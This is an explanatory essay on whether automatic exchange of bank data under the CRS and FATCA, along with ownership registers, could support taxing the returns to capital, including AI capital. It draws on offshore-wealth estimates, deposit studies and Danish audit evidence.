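# Can Wealth Transparency Support Redistribution in a Highly Automated Economy?

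## How tax authorities learn who owns wealth abroad

People get income mainly from work or from things they own, such as shares, bonds, land and businesses. Wages are much easier to tax because employers report each worker's pay to the tax authority and, in most countries, deduct the tax before paying the worker. Income from ownership comes from more sources, some of them outside the country where the owner lives.

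Owners of capital can hide wealth in ways that employees cannot hide a salary, typically by placing it with a bank outside the jurisdiction of their own tax authority. This difference would matter more in a highly automated economy. If machines did much of today's paid work, wages would make up a smaller part of national income and taxes on wages would raise less, though economic models disagree about how much income would shift from wages to capital. A government that wanted to redistribute would have to collect more from the owners of capital, including the owners of AI companies, models, chips and data centres. Since the mid-2010s, more than 100 governments have built a system for finding wealth held abroad. Could the same system support taxes on the returns to AI capital?

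### Evasion, avoidance and exemption

Whether transparency can support redistribution depends partly on why an owner pays little tax, because secrecy is only one of the reasons. Tax evaders illegally conceal income or assets on which they owe tax. People may own assets offshore, however, as long as they declare the income in their country of residence, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a policy brief for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris.

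Tax avoidance is legal. The taxpayer arranges matters to owe less tax, for example by moving to a low-tax country before selling a company, or by keeping profits inside a holding company instead of paying them out as dividends. Exemption requires no such arrangement, because the legislature has chosen not to tax the income, or not to tax it yet. The most important case for AI capital is the unrealised gain, a rise in the value of an asset that the owner has not sold. If a founder's shares in an AI company rise from €10 million to €100 million in a year and the founder sells none of them, the founder owes no income tax on the €90 million gain in most countries, even if the tax authority knows the exact amount.

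Better information helps most against evasion, where the law already taxes the income but the authority cannot find it. It helps somewhat against avoidance, because officials must see an arrangement before they can challenge it. It cannot end exemptions by itself, because that requires a change in tax law.

### Why asking for records failed

Until the mid-2010s, a tax authority that wanted records from a foreign bank usually had to request them case by case. After the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the G20 group of large economies pushed hard for this method and compelled tax havens to sign at least twelve bilateral agreements to exchange information on request. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, attribute the method's limited effect to gaps in the network of agreements and to the need for an authority to already suspect a particular taxpayer.

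Tax authorities needed grounds for suspicion before they could request information from abroad, but bank secrecy hid the evidence that would have justified a request, such as an account number, a bank statement or a transfer. Residents who had never come to the authority's attention therefore had little reason to worry, even if foreign officials answered requests promptly. Owners could also move their money to a haven that had no agreement with their home country. Parrinello adds that requests often met domestic political obstacles.

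Tax authorities still request information from one another, and these requests now work quite well within their limits. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, writes most international tax standards, and its Global Forum checks whether governments apply the ones on information exchange. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026) counts more than 18,000 requests received by 39 closely monitored jurisdictions in 2023–2024, of which officials answered 84% within six months. Developing countries sent 4,659 requests in 2024, 43% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026). One plausible reason for the growth is that automatic reports now give tax authorities the grounds for suspicion they need to make a request.

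### One account, from the foreign bank to the tax return

Under automatic exchange of information, tax authorities send each other data on foreign-owned financial accounts every year without being asked. The G20 endorsed the idea in September 2013, and in 2014 the OECD set out rules for it in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). A few dozen jurisdictions made the first exchanges in 2017. Most others, including Switzerland and Singapore, followed in 2018.

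Suppose a Danish resident holds €1 million in shares, bonds and cash in her own name at a bank in Singapore. She earns €40,000 a year from them in interest and dividends.

The bank first has to establish where a customer is resident for tax. When she opens the account, she signs a self-certification stating her country or countries of residence and her tax number, and the bank checks it against the other documents it holds. For accounts older than the rules, the bank searches its files for signs of foreign residence, such as a postal address. Reporting depends on residence, so a customer who misstates it, perhaps with papers from a country that sells citizenship, can keep the account from being reported to the right tax authority.

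Once a year the bank reports her account to the Singaporean tax authority rather than the Danish one, because Singaporean law can compel a bank in Singapore to report and Danish law cannot. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014) lists what the report contains: her name, address, tax number, and date and place of birth; the account number and the bank's name; the balance at the end of the year; and the gross interest, dividends, other income and sale proceeds credited to the account during the year. For a simple deposit account, the only income reported is interest.

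If she buys shares for €150,000 and sells them for €200,000, the report shows the gross proceeds of €200,000 but not the taxable gain of €50,000. To calculate the gain, the Danish authority needs the purchase price from her or from older records. An unrealised gain shows up only as a higher balance, mixed with any money she paid in or took out. A wealth tax could use the balance directly, but a tax on gains would need more information than the CRS provides.

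Singapore's authority then sends the data to Denmark within nine months of the end of the year, in a common file format and through the Global Forum's shared transmission system. Denmark sends Singapore the equivalent data on Singaporean residents with Danish accounts. Membership requires this reciprocity, and Boas and colleagues note that in practice it shuts out a number of low-income countries, because a country that cannot collect and send bank data does not receive any. Recipients must also keep the data confidential and use it only for purposes the exchange agreement allows. Curaçao, for instance, has suspended its exchanges while it reviews its own safeguards, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025).

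In the last step, Danish officials have to match each report to a person. They compare tax numbers, names, birth dates and addresses, and accept a match only when a matching score exceeds 99%. This mostly works for accounts that people hold directly. Parrinello gives match rates between 82% and 96% for countries that shared their statistics. But officials can never match any of the reports from about a quarter of the foreign banks that report to Denmark. Nearly all of these are small banks that send fewer than 50 reports a year.

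Once officials have matched the account, they can compare the €40,000 with the foreign income on her tax return. A gap between the two figures justifies further checks but does not prove evasion, because the bank may have made a mistake, she may have entered the income in the wrong box, or a special rate may apply to income from that country. Results vary by country. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, cite a Slovenian finding that taxpayers had already reported only 19.7% of the accounts in the 2023 data, though Slovenian law may not have required them to report some of the others. In the United Kingdom, officials estimated that 4% of the people they could match had underdeclared foreign income in 2018–2019, which cost about £0.3 billion in tax.

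Another weakness is that reports on one year can arrive as late as the following September, when many taxpayers have already filed their returns. Norway gave late data as one reason it made little use of the reports before 2022. Denmark pre-fills tax returns with wages and domestic interest, but not with data from these reports.

The chain also covers only financial accounts, so it misses a house, a gold bar or a block of unlisted shares that the owner holds outside any account. Crypto assets come under separate rules, with first exchanges due in 2027. If our Danish resident held her account through a company, the bank's duty to look for her would depend on how it classified that company.

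### The American system

The United States started earlier and enforces reporting differently. Its Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign financial institutions to report accounts held by US taxpayers and imposes a withholding tax on US payments to institutions that refuse. Few banks can do without American securities and dollar payments, so almost all agreed to report. The US tax authority received the first data, covering 2014, in 2015. Parrinello counts 113 countries with bilateral FATCA agreements.

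FATCA relies on the importance of the US financial market, while countries exchange data under the CRS as equals. The United States therefore receives more under FATCA than it gives. Its tax authority gets enough data to total Americans' holdings in tax havens, which Boas and colleagues estimate at 9.4% of US GDP. In return, Denmark receives data on interest and dividends but not account balances, which would give it little basis for a wealth tax on those accounts. The United States has not joined the CRS, which leaves a large gap in the system's coverage. In its FATCA agreements, the United States acknowledges the need to provide partner countries with equivalent data and makes a political commitment to pursue the necessary rules.

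### What an ownership register adds

Both systems start with an account and rely on a financial institution to identify the person behind it, whereas an ownership register starts with the asset. The register is an official database of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, trust or property, even if someone else is named on paper. A tax official who finds a villa in a company's name can look up the company and, if the entry is truthful, learn who owns the villa without involving a bank.

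Registers could cover much of what the CRS leaves out, including private companies whose shares never pass through a custodian. Campaigners also want to record the owners of assets directly. The Tax Justice Network's *2025 the year tax justice became part of the world's problem-solving infrastructure* (2025) calls such rules critical to enforcing wealth taxes, and Parrinello recommends work towards a global asset registry. The campaign group is arguing for its own programme, but the point about coverage still holds.

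Ownership registers are weaker evidence than bank reports because the information usually comes from the company itself, and an owner who wants to hide can often decide what the company reports. A bank reports balances from its own books and has little to gain from a false figure. Unless officials check entries against other records, a register depends largely on owners' honesty, much as a tax return does.

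### Why a bank's report deters evasion

Third-party reporting means that someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, tells the tax authority about the taxpayer's income or assets. Researchers have repeatedly found that people underreport very little of the income that third parties report, but a good deal of their other income.

Suppose our Danish resident would owe 30% tax on her €40,000, or €12,000. If she declares the income she pays €12,000 for certain. If she hides it she pays nothing unless the authority finds out, in which case she pays the €12,000 plus a surcharge. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *s* for the surcharge as a share of the evaded tax, and *T* for the tax. Hiding the income costs her *p* × (1 + *s*) × *T* on average, and declaring it costs *T*. Evasion pays on average only when

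*p* < 1 / (1 + *s*).

| Surcharge | What she pays if caught | Evasion pays on average if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | €16,800 | 71% |
| 60% | €19,200 | 63% |
| 80% | €21,600 | 56% |
| 100% | €24,000 | 50% |

These thresholds are high. Before automatic exchange, someone with a well-hidden account might reasonably have put her chance of detection at 5%. With a 40% surcharge, hiding the income then saved her €12,000 in tax and cost her €840 on average. Deterring her by punishment alone would have required a surcharge of at least 19 times the tax. Raising the chance of detection is more practical, and a yearly report from the bank does that.

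From July 2012 to July 2013, Denmark ran an amnesty for people who disclosed hidden assets, dropping criminal charges and capping penalties at 60% of the evaded tax. Those who came forward had to pay up to 1.6 times the tax, whereas someone who stayed hidden and expected a 5% chance of detection and a 100% surcharge could expect to pay a tenth of the tax on average. Only 192 taxpayers came forward. The amnesty closed two months before the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, and the low number is consistent with people still thinking discovery unlikely, though fear of publicity may also have kept some away.

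Automatic exchange leads to detection only if the foreign bank reports the account correctly, the home authority matches the report to a taxpayer, and someone acts on the discrepancy. If the first two steps each succeed 90% of the time, which for matching is in line with the rates above, and officials pursue every discrepancy, the chance of detection is 81% and evasion loses money at every surcharge in the table. If officials pursue half of the discrepancies, the chance falls to about 40% and evasion is profitable at every surcharge. On these assumptions, whether evasion is profitable depends more on what the home authority does with the data than on the reporting itself.

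The calculation makes evasion look more attractive than it is because it treats each year separately and assumes that the taxpayer cares only about averages. An account produces a new report every year, and a 40% chance of being caught each year, if independent, gives a 92% chance of being caught at least once in five years. The years are not fully independent, since a bank that omits an account once will probably omit it again. Once officials catch an evader, they can usually reopen earlier years. Most people also dislike large losses, and serious evasion can bring prosecution. But the calculation also assumes that evaders don't change their behaviour, and a determined one can move money out of reach of the reports.

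Reports from foreign banks deter tax evasion less than reports from domestic banks. A domestic bank that misreports risks an audit and a fine from the authority that uses the data. Denmark cannot easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore. Singapore's authority can, but it has a weaker incentive to do so because the tax at stake is Denmark's. Peer reviews suggest that this weakens enforcement. According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025), 97% of the 118 jurisdictions assessed had legal frameworks fully or substantially in line with the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). In reviews of how the rules worked in practice, only 68 of 108 jurisdictions were rated "on track", while 19 were partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. In Denmark, Boas and colleagues find that evasion on offshore income remains an order of magnitude higher than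 on other income that third parties report.

### How much the system covers

According to the same OECD release, 116 jurisdictions had begun automatic exchange by December 2025, and 13 more had committed to do so by 2028. In 2024 they exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, an average of about €76,000 each. Requests for information that year concerned at least 32,000 taxpayers, so automatic exchange covered roughly 5,000 accounts for each taxpayer who was the subject of a request. This report has only regional figures for 2025. Regfollower, a tax news service, reports that 15 Asian jurisdictions received data on 76 million accounts worth €4.1 trillion that year.

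No jurisdiction exchanges account data with all the others. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of partners receiving data rose from 36 to 83 for Switzerland and from 50 to 86 for Singapore. The OECD's records list Russia with no data from 2022 onwards. Developing countries received data on 53 million accounts in 2024 and sent data on 21 million.

The €13 trillion total counts some joint accounts more than once, because banks report the full balance for each holder and only some countries correct for this, according to the 2025 assessment by Boas and colleagues. The OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* sets out amended rules that will require banks to state whether an account is joint and how many holders it has. Most jurisdictions plan to apply them from 2027. The total also includes accounts that belong to ordinary businesses and money that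 its owners had always declared.

The OECD credits exchange of information and related measures with at least €135 billion in additional tax, interest and penalties. That sum includes the proceeds of voluntary disclosure programmes and offshore investigations, and the OECD does not estimate how much governments would have collected without the exchanges. Such totals are not enough to support the claim in the OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025) that co-operation has "effectively put an end to bank secrecy for tax purposes", because they count only the accounts that banks reported.

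## Cross-border statistics on offshore wealth

Researchers need an estimate of offshore wealth from another source to judge how much is missing from the banks' reports. Offshore wealth here means the financial assets, declared or not, that households hold in financial centres outside their country of residence. Economists can estimate it from the gap it leaves in international investment statistics.

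### How missing assets reveal offshore wealth

Suppose a French resident holds $1 million of US shares through a bank in Switzerland. American statisticians see that a foreigner owns the shares and record a $1 million liability to the rest of the world. Swiss statisticians rightly record nothing, because the shares are neither a Swiss asset nor a Swiss liability. French statisticians should record a $1 million asset, but they survey French banks and companies, which have no record of the account. The world's recorded liabilities therefore exceed its recorded assets by $1 million. The worldwide excess gives a rough measure of the securities that households hold through foreign financial centres.

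The economist Gabriel Zucman used this method in 2013 to estimate offshore wealth for 2001–2008. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025) extended the series to 2023 in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023*. Their data on assets came from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) survey of 94 jurisdictions and organisations, and their data on liabilities came from a database of 212 countries.

Some missing assets do not belong to households. The Chinese central bank and the sovereign wealth funds of Gulf states own large portfolios that they do not fully report to the IMF, so Faye and colleagues estimate and subtract these holdings, mostly using American records of foreign holdings. They also correct for hedge funds and Chinese companies registered in the Cayman Islands, and for shares in Irish funds that British residents hold through British institutions. The result depends heavily on such corrections.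 For shares alone, Faye and colleagues find a gap of $5 trillion in 2022, while the economist Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti, using different corrections, finds $2.8 trillion.

The gap covers only securities. Faye and colleagues add bank deposits at a constant 18% of the total, a share that Zucman derived from Swiss data for 2013. They leave out property and direct investments, which in these statistics include any stake above 10% of a company. If the founder of an AI company held a controlling stake through a holding company abroad, that stake would not appear in the estimate.

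### A stable total in new places

Faye and colleagues estimate that offshore wealth was about $13 trillion in 2023. It rose from 2% of world GDP in 1980 to around 10% in the early 2000s and has shown no clear trend since. It stayed near 7% of households' financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. Parrinello's policy brief mistakenly gives the same 7% as a share of world GDP, which would be less than $8 trillion.

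Automatic exchange therefore did not make owners bring most of their wealth home. We can infer little about evasion from this, because the total includes both declared and undeclared wealth. Estimates suggest that owners failed to report 90–95% of offshore wealth in 2007–2008. If all of them had started declaring their accounts in 2017 without moving any money, the total would be the same.

Faye and colleagues infer from the stable total that tax evasion cannot be the main reason for holding wealth offshore today. People also use foreign banks to get better or cheaper investment services, or to avoid currency controls, creditors, a divorcing spouse or sanctions. But the stable total is also consistent with widespread evasion through gaps in the rules, a possibility Faye and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to know what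 each account holder declared to the tax authorities. In Denmark, where researchers could match bank reports with tax records, automatic exchange appears to have closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap.

Estimates of worldwide *untaxed* offshore wealth combine this measured total with an assumption about how much of it is hidden. Oxfam's *Panama Papers 10 year anniversary Methodology note* (2026), for example, puts untaxed offshore wealth at $3.55 trillion in 2024. Oxfam takes its figures from the Global Tax Evasion Report 2024, which sets out three scenarios for the hidden share based on the Danish case. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely other countries resemble Denmark, where the tax authority is unusually well equipped to use the data.

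Swiss banks managed almost half of offshore wealth before the financial crisis of 2008–2009 and 22% in 2023. Faye and colleagues estimate that between 2001 and 2023, Hong Kong's share grew from 4% to 20%, the United Kingdom's from 8% to 20%, Singapore's from 7% to 10% and the United States' from 2% to 10%.

These shares are less certain than the direction of the shift. Switzerland publishes figures on the securities that foreigners hold in its banks, but most centres publish figures only on deposits. Faye and colleagues assume that securities are spread across the other centres in the same way as deposits, and they use their judgement to decide how much of each centre's deposits belongs to households.

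The shift in where offshore wealth is held does not show that owners were avoiding the new rules. Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom all take part in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Wealth has also grown faster among Asia's rich than among the rich elsewhere, and China long channelled foreign investment in its markets through firms based mainly in Hong Kong and Singapore. The growth of the American share is harder to explain without avoidance, since the United States is the one major centre outside the CRS.

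### Did deposits in tax havens fall?

Bank deposits allow a more direct test. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, collects quarterly figures on how much the residents of each country hold in banks abroad. Researchers can measure how deposits in tax havens changed after automatic exchange began, then subtract the change in deposits that the rules should not affect. This method is called difference-in-differences. If deposits in havens fell by 4% while the comparison deposits rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 14 percentage points. The method works only if both groups of deposits would have changed at the same rate without automatic exchange.

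Economists had already used these data to study exchange on request, the older system. Johannesen and Zucman, in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), found that a treaty between, say, France and Switzerland cut French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%. Most of the money went to other havens rather than back home.

In *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) tracked deposits in Guernsey, Hong Kong, the Isle of Man, Jersey and Macau from the end of 2014 to September 2017. They compared these with deposits in non-haven countries, mostly members of the EU and the OECD. Many of the non-haven countries also adopted the CRS, but they held little hidden money that could leave in response. Casi and colleagues first estimated that the CRS reduced deposits in the five havens by 14%. The estimate fell to 11.9% in a revised version and 11.5% in the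 2020 journal article.

*Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), an IMF study, used a longer and wider dataset of deposits in 39 countries, 17 of them havens, from 1995 to mid-2018. Because agreements between two countries may increase ordinary business deposits as well as deter evaders, the study estimated the effect of an agreement on deposits in havens and in other countries separately, then took the difference. On this measure, automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens by 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 37%. (The 25% is a logarithmic coefficient of −0.254 read as a percentage. The exact conversion is 22%.) Exchange on request had no statistically significant effect.

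The 25% estimate pools the CRS with FATCA and the EU Savings Directive, under which EU countries had reported or taxed interest earned by one another's residents since 2005. It comes from the authors' preferred model, which includes a separate time trend for each country's banks. Without those trends, the estimated effect was about 50%.

Beer and colleagues also criticise the 2018 version of the CRS study. Its result seems to depend on the choice of five havens, because the effect was no longer significant when Casi and colleagues used a longer list. Both studies find an effect of the same sign, but its size remains uncertain.

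Both studies also use early data. The period Casi and colleagues cover ends in the quarter when the first jurisdictions exchanged data, and the IMF study ends before Switzerland and Singapore had sent any. Both therefore measure how depositors reacted to the prospect of being reported, before tax authorities had done much with the reports.

*Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023) extended the data to 2019 and used a confidential breakdown that separates households from companies. Household deposits in havens fell by 28.5% after countries signed up to automatic exchange, compared with 12.5% for all depositors other than banks. Unlike the effect of the older treaties, this effect did not fade. But the BIS counts a deposit as a household's only if the household holds it directly, so household deposits would also fall if people moved accounts from their own names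 to shell companies. Bénétrix and colleagues found that financial firms in one haven increased their deposits in others over the same period, which fits that explanation.

Deposits are also a small part of offshore wealth. If they make up 18% of the total, a 25% fall in deposits reduces offshore wealth by less than 5%, and an 11.5% fall reduces it by about 2%. Changes in share prices could easily hide effects of that size. The stable total could not have shown them anyway, because Faye and colleagues assume that deposits have grown in line with securities since 2013. Their series and the deposit studies therefore do not contradict each other.

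### Where the money went

A French resident who empties an account in Jersey may have taken the money home and declared it. She may instead have moved it to a country that reports nothing, used it to buy shares or a house, or put it in a company's name. Jersey's deposits fall by the same amount in every case, but only the first brings in much tax.

Several of the studies found signs of relocation. Casi and colleagues estimate that after the first countries began collecting data for the CRS in 2016, foreign deposits in the United States were about 9% higher than the trend in other non-haven countries would suggest. They call this result preliminary. Because the affected group contains only one country, anything else that drew foreign money to American banks at the time could produce the same pattern.

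Beer and colleagues found something similar using a different method. After havens signed FATCA agreements, deposits from those havens in American banks rose by about 20%, while deposits from havens fell by a similar proportion in other non-haven countries. The American result is at best weakly statistically significant, but it has a plausible explanation. The agreements removed the threat of a withholding tax on money invested through a haven, and the United States neither taxes foreigners' interest on ordinary bank deposits nor tells other governments who owns the company behind an account.

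Bénétrix and colleagues found that households also shifted deposits to other havens that had not joined the system. *Hide seek hide* (2024), a wider study of cross-border investment from 2011 to 2019, found that investors moved assets to jurisdictions that had remained, or recently become, more secretive than others, and that the shift was stronger for assets from lower-income countries. None of these findings show how much of the lost deposits returned to their owners' home countries. Measuring that requires data on individual owners.

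### Reported wealth against estimated wealth

Researchers can also compare the estimate with the wealth that banks report. For 2022, banks reported almost €12 trillion under the CRS, and households held an estimated $11.5 trillion in financial centres. These two global figures are close only by coincidence. Double-counted joint accounts and business accounts inflate the reported figure, which also covers every participating country rather than only financial centres.

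In their 2025 assessment, Boas and colleagues obtained data detailed enough to remove most of these differences for five countries. Of these, only Denmark and Slovenia had already corrected for joint accounts. The correction lowered Denmark's total by 41%, so Boas and colleagues tried the same reduction on the other three countries.

| Country | Reported wealth as a share of estimated offshore wealth | Share if the Danish correction for joint accounts applies |
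|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 63% | 63% (already corrected) |
| Germany | 100% or more | 72% |
| Slovenia | 44% | 44% (already corrected) |
| Spain | 63% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 52% |
| Average | about 70% | 54% |

The Danish correction may not suit the other countries. Companies and other entities hold 82% of the wealth reported to Denmark but only 50% of that reported to Germany and 37% of that reported to the United Kingdom, so joint ownership probably differs too. Parrinello cites a later, preliminary finding that reported wealth in tax havens is about 40% below the estimate. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (2026), Boas, Collin and colleagues collected data from 26 countries and found coverage between 38% and 93% in those with the most detailed figures.

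A 40% gap does not mean that owners hide 40% of their offshore wealth from the tax authority. Some of the missing wealth is in the United States, which reports under FATCA if at all, and the owners may declare it themselves. Some of the gap may be error in the estimate, which is much rougher for single countries than for the world. The method puts Argentina's offshore wealth at 6% of GDP, but Argentinians disclosed assets worth almost 15% of GDP in a 2016 amnesty, which may have included stakes in companies that the estimate leaves out. For the United States it gives 7%, against about 9% in the FATCA data. The coverage figures measure how much of its residents' wealth in financial centres a government could see, which is between half and three-quarters for most of these countries.

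### Countries outside the exchange

Those five countries are all European. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, calculated the share of each region's offshore wealth held in places that have agreed to send data to the owner's country under the CRS or FATCA. The share is close to 100% for North America, Europe and Central Asia. The uncovered share is 48% for the Middle East and North Africa, 37% for sub-Saharan Africa, 26% for East Asia and the Pacific, 24% for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 12% for South Asia. These are minimum gaps, because an agreement does not guarantee that banks report correctly.

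The poorest countries have the most to gain from better coverage relative to their size. Residents of low-income countries hold 11% of their financial wealth offshore, compared with about 7% in richer countries. The reciprocity rule keeps many low-income countries out of the CRS, so Godar and Vergara propose that richer countries send them information without asking for any in return. A few governments could make a large difference, because residents of sub-Saharan Africa hold 28% of their offshore wealth in Switzerland and another 56% in other European centres.

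Limited reporting by the United States affects even countries that take part in information exchange. US banks need not identify or report the people who own the companies that hold accounts with them, and the data the United States sends abroad under FATCA exclude account balances and sale proceeds. Some countries have no agreement to receive even these data. Latin Americans are the most exposed, with 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States, compared with 13% for residents of Europe and Central Asia. Exchange agreements nominally cover 76% of Latin America's offshore wealth, but Godar and Vergara calculate that this coverage falls to 44% if holdings in the United States stay secret in practice.

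This matters for taxing AI capital because an account with an American broker is an obvious place to hold shares in American AI companies. A Latin American investor who holds them there through a shell company can stay hidden from her own tax authority, even if her country exchanges data with every other financial centre.

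## Tax records matched with foreign bank reports

Tax authorities hold both foreign banks' reports on their residents and those residents' tax returns, and a few have let economists link the two for each taxpayer. The most complete evidence comes from Denmark and can be compared with evidence from France and South Africa. In Norway, Switzerland and Colombia, researchers have used bank transfers and tax amnesties to study parts of the same question.

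### Money that Danes brought home

Boas and colleagues linked about 650,000 reports a year from foreign banks, covering 2016–2019, to Danes' tax returns, official wealth records and cross-border bank transfers. According to the reports, Danish households held the equivalent of 4.3% of GDP in foreign accounts. About 30% of the richest 0.01% of households had such an account, compared with fewer than 5% of households in the bottom 99% of the wealth distribution. The richest 0.01% also owned about half of the wealth that Danes held directly in tax havens.

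An evader who emptied a Swiss account in 2014 would not appear in these reports, because Swiss banks had not yet begun to send them. Boas and colleagues traced such people through transfers that Danish banks had recorded since 2005. They compared transfers into Denmark from tax haven accounts that the recipient owned, which would include evaders bringing money home, with transfers from accounts that someone else owned, such as a fee or wages from a Swiss company. Automatic exchange gave nobody a reason to change the second kind, so those transfers indicate how much the first kind would have grown without it.

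The two kinds of payment moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. In 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, transfers from people's own accounts began to rise relative to the other kind, eventually by about 150%. Almost all of the increase came from the richest 1% of taxpayers, and more than half from the richest 0.1%. People who received more than DKK 500,000 (about $80,000) in at least one year accounted for the entire increase. Excluding people who joined the Danish amnesty of 2012–2013 barely changes the result.

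Most of this money seems to have been undeclared. When someone brought DKK 100 home, their recorded wealth in Denmark rose by DKK 100, but their declared foreign wealth did not fall. It would have fallen if the account had been on their tax return. Three years later, they reported about DKK 4 more in financial income each year and paid about DKK 2.20 more in tax. That fits a tax rate of close to 50% on interest and dividends for wealthy Danes.

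Boas and colleagues estimate that Danes brought home DKK 13.2 billion (about $2 billion) between 2013 and 2019, which reduced the wealth they held directly in havens by about a third. The estimate falls to DKK 7.2 billion when the comparison is transfers from people's own accounts in non-haven countries, which also rose, by 60%. Boas and colleagues prefer their main comparison because it has more years of data from before 2013. Using both comparisons at once gives DKK 13.8 billion.

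### Accounts that Danes began to declare

Owners could also leave the money abroad and start paying tax on it. About 15,000 Danes declared foreign financial income in 2015, and almost 50,000 did so in 2020. Extending the earlier trend suggests that automatic exchange accounts for about 30,000 of the 2020 declarers. The timing supports this, because declarations jumped for 2016 among people with accounts in countries that first reported on that year, and a year later among those with accounts in countries that first reported on 2017.

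Most of the new declarations were small. The number of people declaring less than DKK 1,000 of foreign income grew almost sixfold, while the number declaring more than DKK 100,000 stayed on its earlier trend. Many of the new accounts were in countries that are not tax havens. Boas and colleagues estimate the extra declared income at DKK 63 million a year and use average returns to convert it into about DKK 6 billion of wealth.

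The Danish authority also showed that telling people about the data changes what they declare. In May–July 2018 it informed some taxpayers by letter that it had received reports on their foreign accounts for 2016. In June, 8% of those who received a letter corrected their 2016 tax return, compared with less than 1% of similar taxpayers who received none. Recipients also corrected their 2017 returns more often (15% compared with 7%). Officials did not choose the recipients at random, so the same letter might have a smaller effect on other taxpayers.

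### What random audits found

Some people declared nothing even though their banks had reported them. To measure this, Boas and colleagues designed an audit experiment with the tax authority. They identified 3,655 people who had declared at least DKK 5,000 (about $800) less in interest and dividends for 2019 than their banks had reported. Officials audited nearly all of the 100 with the largest gaps and a random sample of the rest, 543 people in total.

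An estimated 78% of the 3,655 had underdeclared, based on the sample. The share was only 45% among the 100 with the largest gaps, where the bank or the taxpayer had often made a mistake. Across the whole group, undeclared income came to about half of the gap between the two sets of figures.

Foreign banks had misreported about DKK 43 million of income in these cases. The figure or currency was wrong for 39% of this amount, the taxpayer did not have the account or income for 22%, and the money was not interest or dividends for 20%. Taxpayers had also put DKK 15 million in the wrong box, declared it through another person, such as a spouse, or netted it against other income. These errors make it risky to correct tax returns automatically. Foreign withholding taxes add to the difficulty, because 81% of the dividends came from a different country than the one that sent the report. For example,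 a Luxembourg bank may report a Dutch dividend that the Netherlands has already taxed.

The audits produced DKK 18.5 million in extra tax, but only DKK 6.5 million of it was on the interest and dividends that had triggered the audits. The rest was on other undeclared income, such as capital gains on assets held abroad. This matters for taxing AI capital, whose owners receive much of their return as capital gains. Bank reports do not show these gains, but they can still lead auditors to them.

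Boas and colleagues estimate that Danes evaded tax on at least 16% of the interest and dividends that foreign banks reported. Earlier audits found evasion below 1% on income that Danish employers and banks reported, and about 40% on income from self-employment.

### Accounts that banks did not report

These audits could cover only people whose banks had sent a report. To look for missing reports, Boas and colleagues used the transfer records again. They found 20,383 people who had moved money to or from their own account in the same foreign country in both 2019 and 2020. They must all have had an account there at the end of 2019, so a bank in that country should have reported them. Officials could match only 48% of them to a report.

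Some of the other reports probably arrived without enough detail to identify the owner. Danish officials could match 68% of all reports on individuals that year. If the same rate applied to these 20,383 people, 48% of whom were matched, then reports arrived for about 71% of them and not for the remaining 30% or so. The unreported accounts were smaller than average and held about 17% of the group's foreign wealth. The estimated share of missing reports fell from 81% in 2016, the first year, to 26% in 2018.

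The causes could be deliberate evasion, a bank not knowing where a customer lives, or a legal loophole such as purchased citizenship. Tax havens performed about as well as other OECD countries, while other countries outside the OECD did worse. Banks were more likely to report in countries where the tax authority already used their data to fill in residents' tax returns, probably because those banks had reporting systems in place.

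The 30% figure may not apply to all account holders. Careful evaders would avoid transfers to Danish banks, which report them, so the sample may contain too few such evaders. But people may be more willing to make transfers if they know that their foreign bank does not report them.

### How the fall of about 70% adds up

Boas and colleagues combine these results to estimate what happened to the wealth that would have stayed hidden without automatic exchange.

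| What happened to the wealth by 2019–2020 | DKK billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad and began to declare it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Owners did not declare it, but officials could find it by audit | 3.6 | 12% |
| It remained out of reach | 7.3 | 24% |
| Total that would have stayed hidden | 30.1 | 100% |

The first three rows add up to 76%, but officials had corrected only about DKK 1 billion of the DKK 3.6 billion that audits could reach. If only that corrected amount is counted, the offshore tax gap fell by 67%. The headline figure of about 70% is between the two.

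Total hidden wealth is the least certain number in the table. Boas and colleagues estimate that Danes would have held DKK 77.5 billion directly abroad without automatic exchange, then subtract the DKK 47.4 billion that owners would have declared anyway, which they infer from past trends in declared income. The confidence interval for the subtracted amount runs from DKK 23.3 billion to DKK 71.5 billion. If owners would have declared only DKK 23.3 billion, about DKK 54 billion would have stayed hidden, and the same responses would have reduced it by 42%. Their 56–95% range for the reduction allows for uncertainty in the responses but keeps the total fixed.

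Two checks support the central estimate. A separate method, based on international investment statistics, gives DKK 27.2 billion of hidden wealth, although it assumes that hidden wealth stayed at its 2007 share of GDP. Using the lower estimate of DKK 7.2 billion for money brought home reduces both the total and the response, so the share in the first three rows falls only from 76% to 70%.

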